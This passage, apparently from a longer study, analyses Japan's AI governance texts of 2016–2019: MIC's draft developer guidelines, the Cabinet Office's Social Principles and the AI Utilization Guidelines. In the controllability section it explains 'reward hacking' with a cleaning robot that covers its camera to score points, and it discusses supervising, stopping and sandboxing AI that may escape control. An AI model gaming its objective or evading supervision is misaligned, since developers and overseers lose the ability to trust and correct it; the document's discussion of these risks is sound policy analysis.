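In October, Yanagawa also asked whether the board saw progress in AI as something that happened to society or something society could direct. Harayama answered that the board had started by assuming research would continue. Matsuo objected that people should decide what kind of future they wanted. The officials compromised in their draft conclusion, writing that Japan should guide AI progress rather than slow it. That is enough for most of the board's cases, but not for a system that people might be unable to correct, because the first question there is whether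 to build it at all.

In the column, the officials confidently ruled out superintelligence for decades to come. That confidence is now hard to defend because engineers have extended machine learning into systems that complete long tasks with little supervision, though these systems have not settled the debate.

Hashimoto's autonomous systems are now an ordinary subject of policy. In June 2026 the Cabinet Office received 8,774 comments in five days on its draft basic plan for AI, about 80 times as many as the board's questionnaire had received. The first opinion in its summary of the main responses is that the government should work out how far people should be involved when AI makes long chains of decisions and actions by itself. By then Matsuo chaired the Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy, and Harayama and Ema were members.

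## The 2017 Draft Guidelines for AI developers

While the Cabinet Office's advisory board was preparing a report that left out distant technology, MIC's experts were writing guidelines that covered it. Their council, the Conference toward AI Network Society, first met on 31 October 2016. On 28 July 2017 it released draft guidelines for AI developers, with nine principles, "for International Discussions" (MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017)).

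### The conference and its timetable

MIC formed the conference by reorganising the Review Conference of early 2016 and gave it two subcommittees. One, under Susumu Hirano, worked on the guidelines. The other, under Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo, studied the effects of networked AI on society and the economy.

Hirano's group had 37 members, according to the conference (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議) in its *報告書2017（案）* (2017) ("Report 2017 (draft)"). They included four practising lawyers, several law professors, the secretary-general of an internet users' association, and executives from NEC, Fujitsu, NTT Data, Hitachi, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan and Google. Other members were Hiroshi Yamakawa, who was trying to build general AI, and Yutaka Matsuo, who doubted that AI could create better AI without people. NTT Data, IBM Japan and Hitachi sent deputies in place of their executives to the group's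 meeting on 20 April 2017, according to the minutes of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

The public could comment in two rounds. The first, from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, covered eleven groups of issues that officials at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had drawn up in December, from the meaning of basic terms to ways of making the principles effective. The second, from 14 June to 7 July 2017, covered a draft of the conference's report, including the guidelines.

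Between the two rounds, MIC held an international forum in Tokyo on 13 and 14 March. Speakers included Greg Corrado of Google and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. According to MIC (総務省), the participants discussed soft law and developers' accountability, and broadly agreed on the need to continue open, global discussion and build consensus through it.

### Five basic philosophies

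The conference wanted to increase the benefits of AI and limit its risks, so as to protect users, stop harm from spreading and bring about the Wisdom Network Society. It wrote for an international readership because a networked service and its faults can reach users in other countries at once. Tsuchiya (2018), who presented the draft at a United Nations forum on the information society, similarly argued for guidelines that many countries and groups would share.

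The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the five philosophies in the full Japanese text:

1. Achieve a human-centred society in which everyone benefits from living with AI networks, and which respects human dignity and individual autonomy.
2. Share non-binding guidelines and good practice internationally among developers, users, governments and others.
3. Balance benefits against risks, with the greatest possible respect for democratic values such as academic freedom and freedom of expression.
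4. Stay neutral between technologies, and do not place an excessive burden on developers.
5. Keep reviewing the guidelines, and revise them flexibly with the people they affect.

Only the first describes the society the conference wanted. The third and fourth largely protect developers, and a company that did not want to follow one of the nine principles could have cited either as a reason.

### What counted as AI

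The conference defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or program while in use, for instance by learning from data. It chose this criterion because a program that changes after release may create risks that its developer cannot foresee or prevent. It defined an AI system as anything that contains AI software, such as a robot or a cloud service.

Read literally, the definition might exclude a program that learns in the laboratory and does not change afterwards. A footnote partly addresses this by including changes that result from reasoning over data or interacting with the surroundings through sensors.

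The guidelines covered all developers, including companies that offer their own AI as an online service, but applied only to systems that can connect to a network. They also exempted work in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a well-secured sandbox (an isolated computing environment), until the developer connected the system to a network. The conference justified this exemption by citing academic freedom and the smaller effect of closed work on society. The exemption is sensible for a student project, but for very capable AI it depends on the sandbox containing the system, which is something a developer would also need to test.

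### The nine principles

The conference grouped the principles by purpose. The principle of collaboration mainly serves to increase the benefits of AI, the next six mainly limit its risks, and the last two are meant to make users more willing to accept it.

| Principle | What the conference asked of developers |
|---|---|
| 1. Collaboration | Make systems able to connect and work with others: share information, follow international standards, open up interfaces and license essential patents fairly. Watch for unintended effects of connection. |
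| 2. Transparency | Within reason, make it possible to check a system's inputs and outputs and to explain its judgments. |
| 3. Controllability | Test systems in advance. Pay attention to whether people or other trusted AI can supervise and stop them effectively. |
| 4. Safety | Keep machines from harming people or property, for example by limiting their force or adding automatic brakes. |
| 5. Security | Protect information, prevent outsiders from taking over the system, and build security in from the design stage. |
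| 6. Privacy | Assess the effects on privacy in advance and build protection into the design. |
| 7. Ethics | Respect human dignity and autonomy. Take steps against unfair discrimination caused by biased training data. |
| 8. User assistance | Provide timely information, clear choices, sensible default settings and emergency warnings. Make systems easier for vulnerable people to use. |
| 9. Accountability | Explain the system's technical characteristics, listen to the people it affects, and share information with companies that build services on it. |

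The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' commentary narrows some of the draft's principles. The transparency principle applies to systems that could affect someone's life, body, freedom, privacy or property, and it does not require developers to publish algorithms, source code or training data. A bank could therefore explain why its program refused a loan while keeping the program secret.

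The safety principle concerns harm through "actuators", the motors and other parts with which a machine acts on the physical world. This fits factory robots and self-driving cars, but does not clearly cover a program that gives someone dangerous medical advice. The word "etc." after "actuators" could be read to include such cases, though all the commentary's examples of safety measures are about machines.

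The conference asked developers of self-driving systems that judge whom to protect in an unavoidable accident to explain the design and the reasons for it. It did not decide whom a car should protect. The explanation at least lets the public object before an accident, whereas the Cabinet Office's board had only identified the dilemma.

Under the principle of ethics, the conference asked developers to take account of international human rights law and international humanitarian law, so that AI does not unduly damage "the value of humanity". The reference to humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, is only a few words long, but the Cabinet Office's board had left out military AI altogether.

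### Why the conference added collaboration

Eight of the nine principles came from the list that Sanae Takaichi had given the G7 ministers in 2016. The ninth, collaboration, was new. It was still a provisional item in the officials' paper in December 2016, but by July 2017 it was first on the list.

The subcommittee on social and economic effects imagined ten uses of AI and compared what each could do before and after the systems involved could work together. MIC (総務省) reports that one purpose of this work was to help with drafting the guidelines, because some people had argued that the principles needed a clearer picture of actual uses.

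In its example of a disaster, unconnected systems can already help. A drone can find survivors whom human searchers cannot reach, and another program can advise people in a shelter about their health. Once connected, AI systems could plan the whole rescue as conditions change, sending ambulances along open roads and dividing supplies between shelters. This coordination does not work if each maker uses its own data format.

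The subcommittee also found new dangers in connecting AI systems to each other. Rescuers might overlook people who do not use AI, or unfairly put them last. One shelter's system might request too much for its own residents and disrupt the plan for everyone else. The conference therefore gave collaboration a second purpose of making different developers' precautions work together. It also asked developers to watch for unintended events when their systems connect to others.

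The case for common standards is good, but following the principle can also add risk. MIC's experts had warned in 2016 that failures could spread from one AI to another, and every new connection gives failures another path. The conference asked developers to consider this risk but did not suggest that some systems might be safer unconnected, perhaps partly because MIC is responsible for telecommunications.

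### How to keep a system under control

The conference's advice on controllability covers the time before and after release. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sets it out in two short paragraphs and two footnotes, which amount to four steps:

1. Verify and validate the system in advance. Verification checks formal consistency, and validation checks whether the system is actually suitable.
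2. Try it out in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a secure sandbox, before putting it to practical use.
3. Arrange for people or other trusted AI to supervise it, for example by monitoring it and giving warnings.
4. Make sure that they can respond effectively, by stopping the system, disconnecting it from the network or repairing it.

The conference suggested that developers include in their assessments the risk of "reward hacking", in which a system formally achieves its goal while acting against its developer's intentions. It took the term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever its camera sees no dirt could collect points by covering the camera. An engineer who only verified that the robot followed its scoring rule would miss the problem, but validation would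 show that the floor was still dirty. The conference also suggested that developers consider whether a system might start doing unintended things as it learned from use.

That second risk limits the value of advance testing, because a developer can only test the program as it is at the time, and by the conference's definition the program may change afterwards. Much of the risk therefore has to be managed through supervision after release.

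People are often too slow to catch errors in AI systems. Self-driving cars that share data could pass on a false warning faster than an operator could read it, so it makes sense to have another AI watch for such errors. But the Conference toward AI Network Society did not explain what would make an AI "trusted". A supervising program could share the faults of the program it supervises, particularly if both had learned from the same data, and someone would still have to check the supervisor. The conference knew the technology was immature, and in its list of future tasks it called for research on AI that can monitor, warn, stop, disconnect or repair other AI.

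The ten imagined uses helped less with loss of control than with collaboration. The subcommittee did not record this risk case by case because it reasoned that all ten uses shared it, along with poor security and opacity. It rightly added that a risk common to all the uses was more important for that reason. But the decision meant that nobody worked out how an operator would stop the disaster-planning system halfway through a rescue, or who would take over from it.

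A 2019 MIC table compares the draft with the Cabinet Office's Social Principles and seven other texts. It summarizes controllability with the same main points: advance checks, sandbox trials, and supervision and response by people or trusted AI.

### From "ensuring" to "paying attention"

The principle itself had weakened since 2016. The table below compares the verbs in the G7 handout, MIC's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with those in the 2017 Japanese text.

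| Principle | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, controllability, security | Ensure | Pay attention to |
| User assistance, safety, privacy | Give consideration | Give consideration |
| Ethics | Respect | Respect |
| Accountability | Accomplish | Make efforts towards |
| Collaboration | (not on the list) | Pay attention to |

The conference softened the firm verbs and left the weaker and vaguer ones unchanged. In 2016, developers were to ensure that humans could control an AI system. In 2017, they were to pay attention to its controllability, and the one-sentence principle no longer mentioned humans. The commentary did mention humans, but it allowed other AI to share the task of control. It also still listed ensuring controllability as a purpose, but only as far as the technology allows.

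MIC (総務省) did not publish a specific reason for changing "ensure" to "pay attention to", but the change is consistent with its general account of the redrafting. After the first round of comments, MIC clarified that the guidelines would list matters for developers to bear in mind rather than set standards for them to obey. Developers would then explain to users and others how they had dealt with these matters.

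The change made the principle more realistic, but also very easy to satisfy. A company could study a system, conclude that nobody would be able to stop it, and still comply when releasing it, because it only had to pay attention to the problem. As a middle course, the conference could, for example, have asked developers not to connect a system to a network until they had shown that they could shut it down. Compliance would have been possible to check, and developers would not have had to promise perfect control.

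### Computer scientists and lawyers

The experts disagreed about controlling AI. For *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Wright interviewed someone who had helped draft MIC's principles. The interviewee found it hard to reconcile the views of computer scientists who thought future AI would be uncontrollable with those of legal scholars who insisted on control.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because one is a prediction and the other is a demand. If both are right, nobody should build the AI in question, or at least release it. The conference did not draw this conclusion, which would have been hard to reconcile with its promise not to obstruct any particular technology.

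It settled on general wording instead. "We refrained from writing principles in a manner like legal code or hard law," the interviewee explained. A computer scientist could accept a principle about paying attention to controllability because it did not guarantee success, and a lawyer could accept it because the principles still included control. Both could also accept the clause "as far as possible in light of the technology", since each side could form its own view of what would be possible.

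This account comes from one person, whom Wright interviewed in 2021, and concerns MIC's principles in general rather than this one verb, but it is a believable explanation of the wording. The compromise let the group finish a draft in nine months, but developers could not tell from it what the experts would want them to do with a system that turned out to be uncontrollable, the question on which the experts had disagreed.

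### Objections in the public comments

Developers had some reason to expect regulation. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (April 2016) reported that the Japanese government wanted international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply". The language of "ensuring" in the eight principles that followed would not have reassured them.

One objection in the first round was that the officials had not defined AI, so ordinary software companies could not tell whether the guidelines covered them and might hold back from new work. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications replied that it had left the term undefined because researchers had no agreed definition, and that it would now supply one for the guidelines.

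Another objection concerned people who write AI software without building the finished product. Someone who writes an image-recognition program may not know whether a customer will put it in a toy or a car, and cannot make the car safe. The commenter thought that responsibility for control, security and safety should rest mainly with whoever develops the whole system or network. MIC largely agreed, answering that the principles were about systems rather than software on its own.

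MIC also responded to worries about particular methods by promising not to hinder deep learning, whose results are hard to explain, or agile development, in which programmers release early versions and improve them step by step. Developers could apply the principles differently depending on their technology.

These complaints were reasonable, and MIC dealt with most of them. It did not name the commenters in its summary, so it is hard to tell which comments came from companies and which from academic researchers.

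### The argument over general AI

In the second round, a commenter wanted the conference to leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general, human-level abilities. According to the summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the commenter argued that AGI faced many technical problems, that nobody could say when it would be ready, and that guidelines for something so distant might restrict the freedom of research.

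The conference kept AGI within the scope of the draft guidelines. Its definition of AI mainly covered the specialised systems already in use, but also included any later AI that could change its own outputs or program. MIC (総務省) gives seven reasons, several of which concern uncertainty. Experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive, AI was developing quickly and unpredictably, and many people saw no sharp line between specialised and general AI. The conference also thought it had to address fears about autonomous AI to gain the public's trust, and it noted that foreign initiatives, including the Asilomar principles, were already considering such systems.

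The forecasts it cited differed widely. A 2016 White House report endorsed the view that AGI was at least decades away, but also noted that half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more. Yamakawa's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative expected it within ten to twenty years.

Most conference members supported the broad definition. The final text also records a minority opinion that matches the public comment almost word for word, so the conference probably either copied it from the comment or heard it from the same source.

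The majority, who wanted to include AGI, had the better argument. To exclude it, the conference would have had to decide where specialised AI ends, and the general-purpose models now in wide use show how difficult that would have been. Including AGI also posed little threat to research, since the guidelines were voluntary and did not apply to closed laboratories. But the minority could fairly have questioned what including AGI achieved, because the conference wrote no separate advice for it. AGI developers would have had the same four steps to follow as makers of cleaning robots.

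### Did Preferred Networks leave?

It is uncertain whether Preferred Networks, the deep-learning company whose head sat on the Cabinet Office's advisory board, left the conference in protest at the draft. Nobody from the company is on the June 2017 lists of the conference and its two subcommittees, but this could mean either that it had resigned or that it had never joined.

In a statement to the Cabinet Office's council on social principles in May 2018, Preferred Networks pointed out that "AI" can mean a field of research or intelligent information systems in general. It wanted anyone using the second meaning to specify which systems they meant, because the discussion would be very different for each. It treated AGI, which it did not yet consider technically feasible, as a separate case. The company probably disliked the conference's broad definition, then, but its statement is not evidence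 that it walked out.

### MIC's promise not to regulate

MIC (総務省) mainly answered its critics by saying that the guidelines were not a first step towards regulation. In June 2017 it described the future guidelines as "non-binding" soft law, and in July it strengthened the same sentence to say "non-regulatory and non-binding". The conference's reason, given in the preface, was that AI technology was still developing.

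The promise appears sincere from the text, but it could not bind later governments. Voluntary guidelines can also have unintended legal effects. After an accident, for example, a court might look at them to decide what a careful developer would have done.

The conference wanted the principles to influence behaviour. It expected standards bodies to publish recommended models, and governments to support developers and bring them together with users. Under the accountability principle, it asked developers to explain their systems in light of the other eight principles. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic programs could then ask each maker how it had tested for loss of control and buy from the one with the better answer, but if neither replied, the hospital could only look for another maker.

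## The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, 2019

MIC wrote its 2017 draft for developers. In April 2018, MIC, the Cabinet Office and four other ministries set up a council to write principles for society as a whole. The operating rules they issued on 25 April set the aim of producing principles that Japan could bring to discussions at the G7 and the OECD. The council was to draw on MIC's draft, the AI society's ethical guidelines and principles for using AI that Keidanren, the business federation, was still writing.

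### Eight meetings in 2018

Osamu Sudoh chaired the council, which met about once a month from 8 May to 13 December 2018. Members spent much of the first meeting on Japan's weak position in the AI industry. According to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), the vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, compared it to losing 5–0 in an away match. Yutaka Matsuo said that the exercise would be pointless unless Japan won in industry.

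Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, disagreed. Japan meant to offer the principles to the world, so he thought the members should discuss what was good for humanity rather than winning and losing. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, said the two aims could fit together. He argued that other governments would ignore principles that openly favoured Japanese companies, so the council needed fine words that still gave Japan as much advantage as possible.

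The title was also in dispute. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan found "human-centric" meaningless, because people make AI and are therefore already at its centre. Hori worried that "AI society" sounded like a society of AIs. Sudoh kept "human-centric", a term familiar in Europe and America that G7 ministers had used in September 2017.

The term "AI-Ready" came from Keidanren, where Kitano led the task force on AI. Ataka wanted Japan to propose an "AI-Ready planet". At the third meeting, members from the Japan Medical Association, an insurance company and NEC gave talks on the AI-Ready Society, and the council discussed a first outline of its text, according to the Cabinet Office.

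### The 25 members

The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* ends with a list of the council's 25 members. Going by their posts, eleven worked for companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Preferred Networks. Six were university researchers and four came from public research institutes. The other four were a commercial lawyer, a director of the Japan Medical Association, Matsuo as chairman of the Japan Deep Learning Association, and Noriko Kondo, who ran a volunteer group that helps older people use technology.

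Kondo, the only member from a grassroots group, was enthusiastic about AI and told the first meeting that it might help to prevent dementia. No member represented a trade union, a consumer group or a human rights organisation. The council therefore knew much more about building and selling AI than about how it affects the people subject to it.

*Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision of “Social Principles of Human-Centric AI”* (Maruyama, 2023) uses quantitative text analysis of the minutes of the eight meetings to trace which topics members discussed at each one. (The author is not Hiroshi Maruyama, who sat on the council for Preferred Networks.) Counting words is a reasonable way to identify when a topic entered the discussion. It is less useful for explaining the final wording, because members did much of the drafting by email and made some of their most important choices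 at a further meeting in February 2019 that was not one of the eight.

### The draft of December 2018

On 27 November 2018 the business newspaper Nikkei reported on its front page that the principles would centre on companies' accountability, and mentioned legislation. Worried companies contacted the officials. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Sudoh said at the eighth meeting that neither the government nor the chair had any such plan and that the principles would not be binding. When Yutaka Hatori of the Japan Medical Association asked whether breaking them might carry a penalty, Sudoh answered that the principles were ideals. They were also for the near future, by which Sudoh meant the present and the next few years.

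The members argued at length over one clause. The draft prohibited uses of AI that infringed the rights guaranteed by "the Constitution of Japan". Kitano pointed out that this constitution is almost impossible to amend, so the clause might leave out rights that people came to recognise later. Ohya offered two alternatives:

- "The constitution and international standards" would let readers in each country think of their own constitution, with human rights treaties as a common minimum. The treaties also mention privacy, which Japan's constitution does not list.
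- "Fundamental human rights" alone would provoke fewer arguments, but a government could then claim that national unity was one of those rights.

The lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka preferred the second, because a totalitarian state could write a constitution that limited religious freedom, but the council chose the first. Fukuoka's worry was sound, but the reference to international standards largely addresses it, and a clause that refers to treaties is easier to apply than one that leaves readers to decide what counts as a right.

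The council also dropped a ban on military AI that Ataka had proposed at the first meeting. A council member whom Wright interviewed for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* recalled a proposed principle in the spirit of Article 9 of the constitution, in which Japan renounces war. Most members hesitated to put something so political into an official document, and they dropped the principle so that other countries could accept the text. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi had already argued that principles were useless unless both the United States and China agreed to them, a standard that rules out almost any limit on weapons.

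### What industry asked for

The Cabinet Office published the draft at the end of 2018 and took comments from 15 January to 14 February 2019. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, eight individuals sent 23 comments and ten organisations sent 92. The organisations were mostly technology companies and trade associations, including Intel, IBM Japan, Fujitsu, Salesforce and JEITA, the electronics industry's association.

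On 15 February, the day after the comment period closed, the government re-established the council with a slightly different name and a higher position. The principles would now go to a council of ministers under the chief cabinet secretary, which would make them the view of the whole government. The members met on 28 February to review the officials' revisions and settled the remaining points by email. The ministers adopted the principles on 29 March 2019.

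The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an international trade group for software companies, made some of the most specific requests. The table compares them with the text the government adopted.

| What the BSA wanted | Final text |
|---|---|
| Free movement of data between countries and no barriers to foreign AI services | Mentions using data "across national borders", with privacy and security protected, but does not promise free movement |
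| Recognition that not all AI increases privacy risks, and safeguards for AI that does | Includes both |
| A less absolute statement that AI cannot always deal with rare events and attacks | Keeps the warning but limits it to current technology |
| An assessment of how much explanation is appropriate, in place of a duty to explain | Keeps the duty, but the explanation depends on the use and the situation |
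| More attention to international coordination | Includes a passage on it |
| Free public access to non-confidential government data | Does not include it |
| An independent advisory body with public and private members | Does not include it |

The BSA was most successful when it asked for qualifications, but neither of its two requests for specific government action succeeded. Other organisations had made some of the same requests, so the BSA may not be responsible for every change.

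The Cabinet Office's minutes of 28 February record the reasons for several of the results. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN noted that Japanese privacy law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protection, so the government could not promise free movement of data without contradicting itself. Kitano thought the sentence on government data set no limits and would commit the government to opening all its data. Tomoyuki Higuchi, a statistician, defended the warning about rare events because it was meant to stop people from trusting AI beyond its abilities.

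JEITA's suggestion to leave room for people to step in, so that automation did not go too far, mattered most for safety. The officials drafted a sentence about designing systems in which a person could intervene and judge, and mentioned that the European Union's draft guidelines had a similar idea, such as a stop button. The members removed the sentence. Kitano argued that when an AI is reliably better than people, human intervention makes the result worse and may lead to deaths. Hori gave the example of avoiding aircraft collisions, where AI usually did better than a human.

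This is a good argument against making a person approve every manoeuvre but a poor one against a stop button, which people need when a system is performing worse than its record suggests. Kitano had briefly proposed a separate item on designs that allow intervention in some situations, which would have met both concerns, but the idea went no further. The final text has no principle of controllability, although Nishimura & Asahi, Fukuoka's law firm, had told its clients when introducing the December draft that autonomous AI might escape human control.

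### No definition of AI

The council declined to define AI. It wrote that researchers had no clear definition and that it would regard AI as "highly complex information systems in general". The Japanese Bankers Association, JEITA and Fujitsu complained that this was too broad.

An earlier version had focused on systems that change themselves by learning from data about their surroundings. Nakagawa recalled that Hiroshi Maruyama had objected that a program like AlphaGo can also improve by playing against itself. Preferred Networks, Maruyama's company, had warned the council in May that what counts as AI keeps changing. Search algorithms, for example, were once considered AI research but are now considered ordinary computing.

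Kitano had a more practical reason. AI is usually one part of a larger system, and under a narrow definition, companies would argue endlessly about whether their products were AI.

The broad wording does close that loophole. If a welfare office rejects claims using thousands of rules that officials wrote by hand, a claimant needs an explanation just as much as if a program had learned the rules from data. But the wording also covers payroll software and railway signals, and a company cannot tell from it which of its systems the council meant. This does little harm as long as the principles are voluntary. A ministry that wanted to turn them into law would first have to write the definition that the council avoided.

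### Three values

The text has three layers: values, the social changes needed to use AI well, and principles. The values are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

Under dignity, the council warned against a society in which people depend too much on AI, or in which someone uses AI to control human behaviour "through the excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience". It said people should use AI as a tool to do more creative and challenging work. Kitano had wanted a more positive opening, but the warning stayed first. Nakagawa wanted "overly" before "dependent", since some dependence on AI is unavoidable.

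Diversity and inclusion means that people with different backgrounds and values can pursue their own well-being. Sustainability means using AI to create businesses, reduce inequality and deal with problems such as climate change. These two values mostly describe what AI should help to achieve, while dignity is the only value that clearly rules anything out.

### The AI-Ready Society

The council defined an AI-Ready Society as one that has made the changes needed to get the most out of AI, or that can introduce AI immediately when it needs to. The council saw such a society as the route to Society 5.0. It called for five kinds of change and, at Intel's suggestion, described them as equally important.

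| Area | What should change |
|---|---|
| People | Everyone understands the strengths and weaknesses of AI, including three sources of biased data: statistics, social conditions and malice. Enough people can design and build AI systems. |
| Social systems | Health care, finance, transport, energy and other services can adapt as AI develops, and share a common platform for data. |
| Industry | Work becomes more flexible, companies compete fairly and investors support start-ups. |
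| Support for innovation | Researchers, companies and the public can use data that AI is able to analyse, with privacy and security protected. |
| Governance | Government, industry, researchers and the public decide together on rules and standards, and listen to people who struggle to be heard. |

Keidanren defined AI-readiness more exactly for companies, setting out five levels in a proposal of 19 February 2019. A company at level 1 does not understand AI and leaves its computer systems entirely to contractors. At level 5, it turns its operations into data in real time and all its staff understand mathematics and AI. A manager can use this scale to see what to do next. The council set no levels or targets for society, so it gave no way to judge whether Japan has become AI-ready. It left many details, such as what schools should teach, to a national AI strategy that the government was preparing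 at the same time.

### Seven principles for lawmakers and officials

The council addressed its seven principles to society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies".

| Principle | What it requires | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | AI does not infringe fundamental rights. People decide for themselves how to use it, and those who develop, supply and use it share responsibility for the results. | How to divide that responsibility, and any means of overruling or stopping a system |
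| Education and literacy | Politicians and managers understand AI accurately. Everyone can learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, from early childhood to old age. | Who pays, and how much understanding is enough |
| Privacy | AI that uses personal data, including the government's, respects freedom, dignity and equality. People have a substantial say in managing their data. | A right to refuse automated profiling, which EU law provides |
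| Security | Society studies and manages the risks of AI, and does not depend on one or a few types. | Any duty on a particular operator to test a system |
| Fair competition | No country or company uses a dominant position in AI to collect data unfairly. | What counts as dominant or unfair |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | AI does not discriminate without justification. People get suitable explanations and chances to discuss its use. | A measure of fairness, and compensation for those whom AI treats unfairly |
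| Innovation | Universities, companies and countries work together and share data. The government reforms regulations that stand in the way. | Which regulations are worth keeping |

JEITA and one individual asked why society should not rely on a single kind of AI. The officials replied that variety makes society more resilient to attacks and accidents. If every bank used the same program to judge loans, an error could cut off credit to the same customers everywhere, and one successful attack could disable every bank's program. This idea is among the most original in the text, and it applies even to a system that works well in any single bank.

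Another person had proposed two further principles, one on keeping AI diverse and one on preventing connected AIs from reinforcing each other's actions. The officials considered both covered by the security principle, but the final text addresses only diversity. Nakagawa had raised the problem of mutual reinforcement at the first meeting, using the example of automated traders that set off sudden crashes in financial markets. The omission was strange because MIC had spent two years studying networked AI.

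The competition principle reflects the members' anxiety about American and Chinese companies, though it names neither country. Under the principle, even a country that holds most of the resources for AI must not exploit that position to collect data unfairly or infringe other countries' sovereignty. JEITA noticed that the draft could be read as opposing concentration itself, and the revised clause allows concentration and opposes only its abuse. Japan's competition authorities can act against a company that does business in Japan, but no ministry can enforce such a clause against a foreign state, so it works better as a position for trade talks. The officials pointed out that the EU's draft had no principle on competition or innovation and thought Japan could present both as its own contribution.

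Under innovation, the council wrote that the government "must proceed with regulatory reforms" in every field where rules impede the use of AI. The council gave the government few other instructions this direct, and this one was to remove rules. At the first meeting, Ohya had made the opposite case, arguing that light rules in advance could avoid a backlash. When an unregulated technology causes a shock, Ohya said, voters demand strict rules at once, as they had with drones, and companies then need years to get them relaxed. This argument is compatible with removing obsolete regulations, but the council included only the call for reform.

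The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI has two short paragraphs on developers and businesses. The council believed that they should write and follow their own principles, based on the document's values and social principles. The December draft gave six examples of what such principles might cover, but the final text gives none. It also includes no way to check whether a company has written principles or follows them.

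### A test case: automated hiring

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 job applications and scores them with a program trained on ten years of its managers' hiring decisions. The managers rarely hired women who had taken time off to raise children, so the program gives these applicants low scores. The retailer interviews the top 100 and never looks at the rest.

The fairness principle rules out unjustified discrimination by gender. It also means that applicants should learn that the retailer is using AI, how it obtained and used the data, and what it did to make sure the results were appropriate. Under the education principle, managers should know that data can contain the prejudices of the society it came from. If the program also inferred applicants' politics from their social media, the privacy principle would call for particular care. If most retailers bought the same program, a woman rejected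 by one would probably be rejected by all of them. The security principle warns against this kind of dependence.

The human-centric principle helps less in this case than its name suggests. It states that people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use" AI, and the retailer's managers did so when they decided to let a program reject 900 people. The clause protects the choice of whoever uses the system, but the applicants, who have the most to lose, did not choose it. The sentence that the members struck out in February might have covered this case, because a person could then have stepped in and reconsidered a rejection.

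Strictly speaking, the labour ministry would not have to do anything. The OECD's database entry, *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), lists the principles as active but non-binding. A ministry that took them seriously would have at least four decisions to make:

1. Whether the retailer, the maker of the program or both must answer for a discriminatory result.
2. How to measure fairness, for example by comparing the shares of men and women who reach an interview, and how large a gap an employer would have to justify.
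3. What employers must tell applicants, and whether a rejected applicant can ask for a person to look again.
4. How to find out whether employers comply.

The principles give the ministry good reasons to take up all four questions but do not answer any of them. A software company that disliked the ministry's answers could quote the innovation principle and call the new rules an obstacle. Nakagawa had said at the February meeting that more and more employers were using AI in recruitment. Half a year after the government adopted the principles, the personnel magazine *Works* reported that serious discussion of rules for AI in personnel decisions had not begun.

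### Does society have to adapt to AI?

Wright's charge of technological determinism applies most directly to the AI-Ready Society, which the council summed up as "a society adapted to the use of AI". The five areas of change give the charge considerable support, since all five are parts of society and the council made no similar list of ways AI should change.

Wright also finds the text utopian, citing a passage about transcending borders, race, gender and religion. This criticism is less fair, because the passage is part of the innovation principle and mainly concerns cooperation in research and the recruitment of researchers.

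A defender of the council could reply that dignity comes before the AI-Ready Society in the text and limits it. The council also wrote that people must decide what they use AI for, however much work they hand to machines. Many of the changes would be worthwhile in any case. Teaching citizens about biased data, for example, helps a society refuse bad systems as well as use good ones. Legislators later gave dignity the same priority. In a resolution attached to the 2025 AI bill, the upper house of parliament called for AI work to follow the Social Principles and made respect for human dignity its basic condition.

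The success of this reply depends on whether anyone can use the dignity clause to stop a use of AI. If a warehouse's AI system timed workers' every movement and told them when to speed up, the workers could fairly say that it controlled human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. But the council objected only to the "excessive" pursuit of efficiency, and the employer would deny that this was excessive. The council wanted a permanent system in which the public, including people who struggle to be heard, would help settle such questions, but it did not specify which ministry should set one up.

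## The AI Utilization Guidelines, 2019

MIC's experts had noted in their 2017 draft for developers that AI systems can change after release as they learn from use. Customers might, for example, teach a thoroughly tested translation program errors or insults through their corrections. Developers could not prevent this on their own, so the experts wrote a second set of principles for the people who supply and use AI services. The Conference toward AI Network Society published its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* on 17 July 2018 and the final guidelines on 9 August 2019.

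The Social Principles, adopted between those two dates, gave the conference another reason to continue. The Cabinet Office's council had told companies to write and follow their own AI principles but had left practical guidance to others. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents the final guidelines as a commentary that companies can consult when writing and following those principles.

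A company chooses which of the ten principles suit its use of AI and decides how far to follow each. During the public consultation, which drew 15 comments in June and July 2019, one commenter argued that a text whose readers can pick and choose is a reference work. The conference responded by adding the subtitle "Practical Reference", according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). Another commenter wanted the chapter on the principles to mention that they were non-binding. The ministry's *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方* replied by pointing to a footnote explaining that nobody should apply the text word for word like a law.

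This freedom is reasonable, since a translation service has little need for advice about motors and brakes. But a company can also skip a principle because it is expensive to follow, and the conference did not ask companies to explain their choices. It is hard to tell how companies used this freedom. The OECD's *AI Utilisation Guidelines*, a database entry last updated in September 2022, classifies the guidelines as self-regulation and lists no evaluation of them.

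### Who counts as a user

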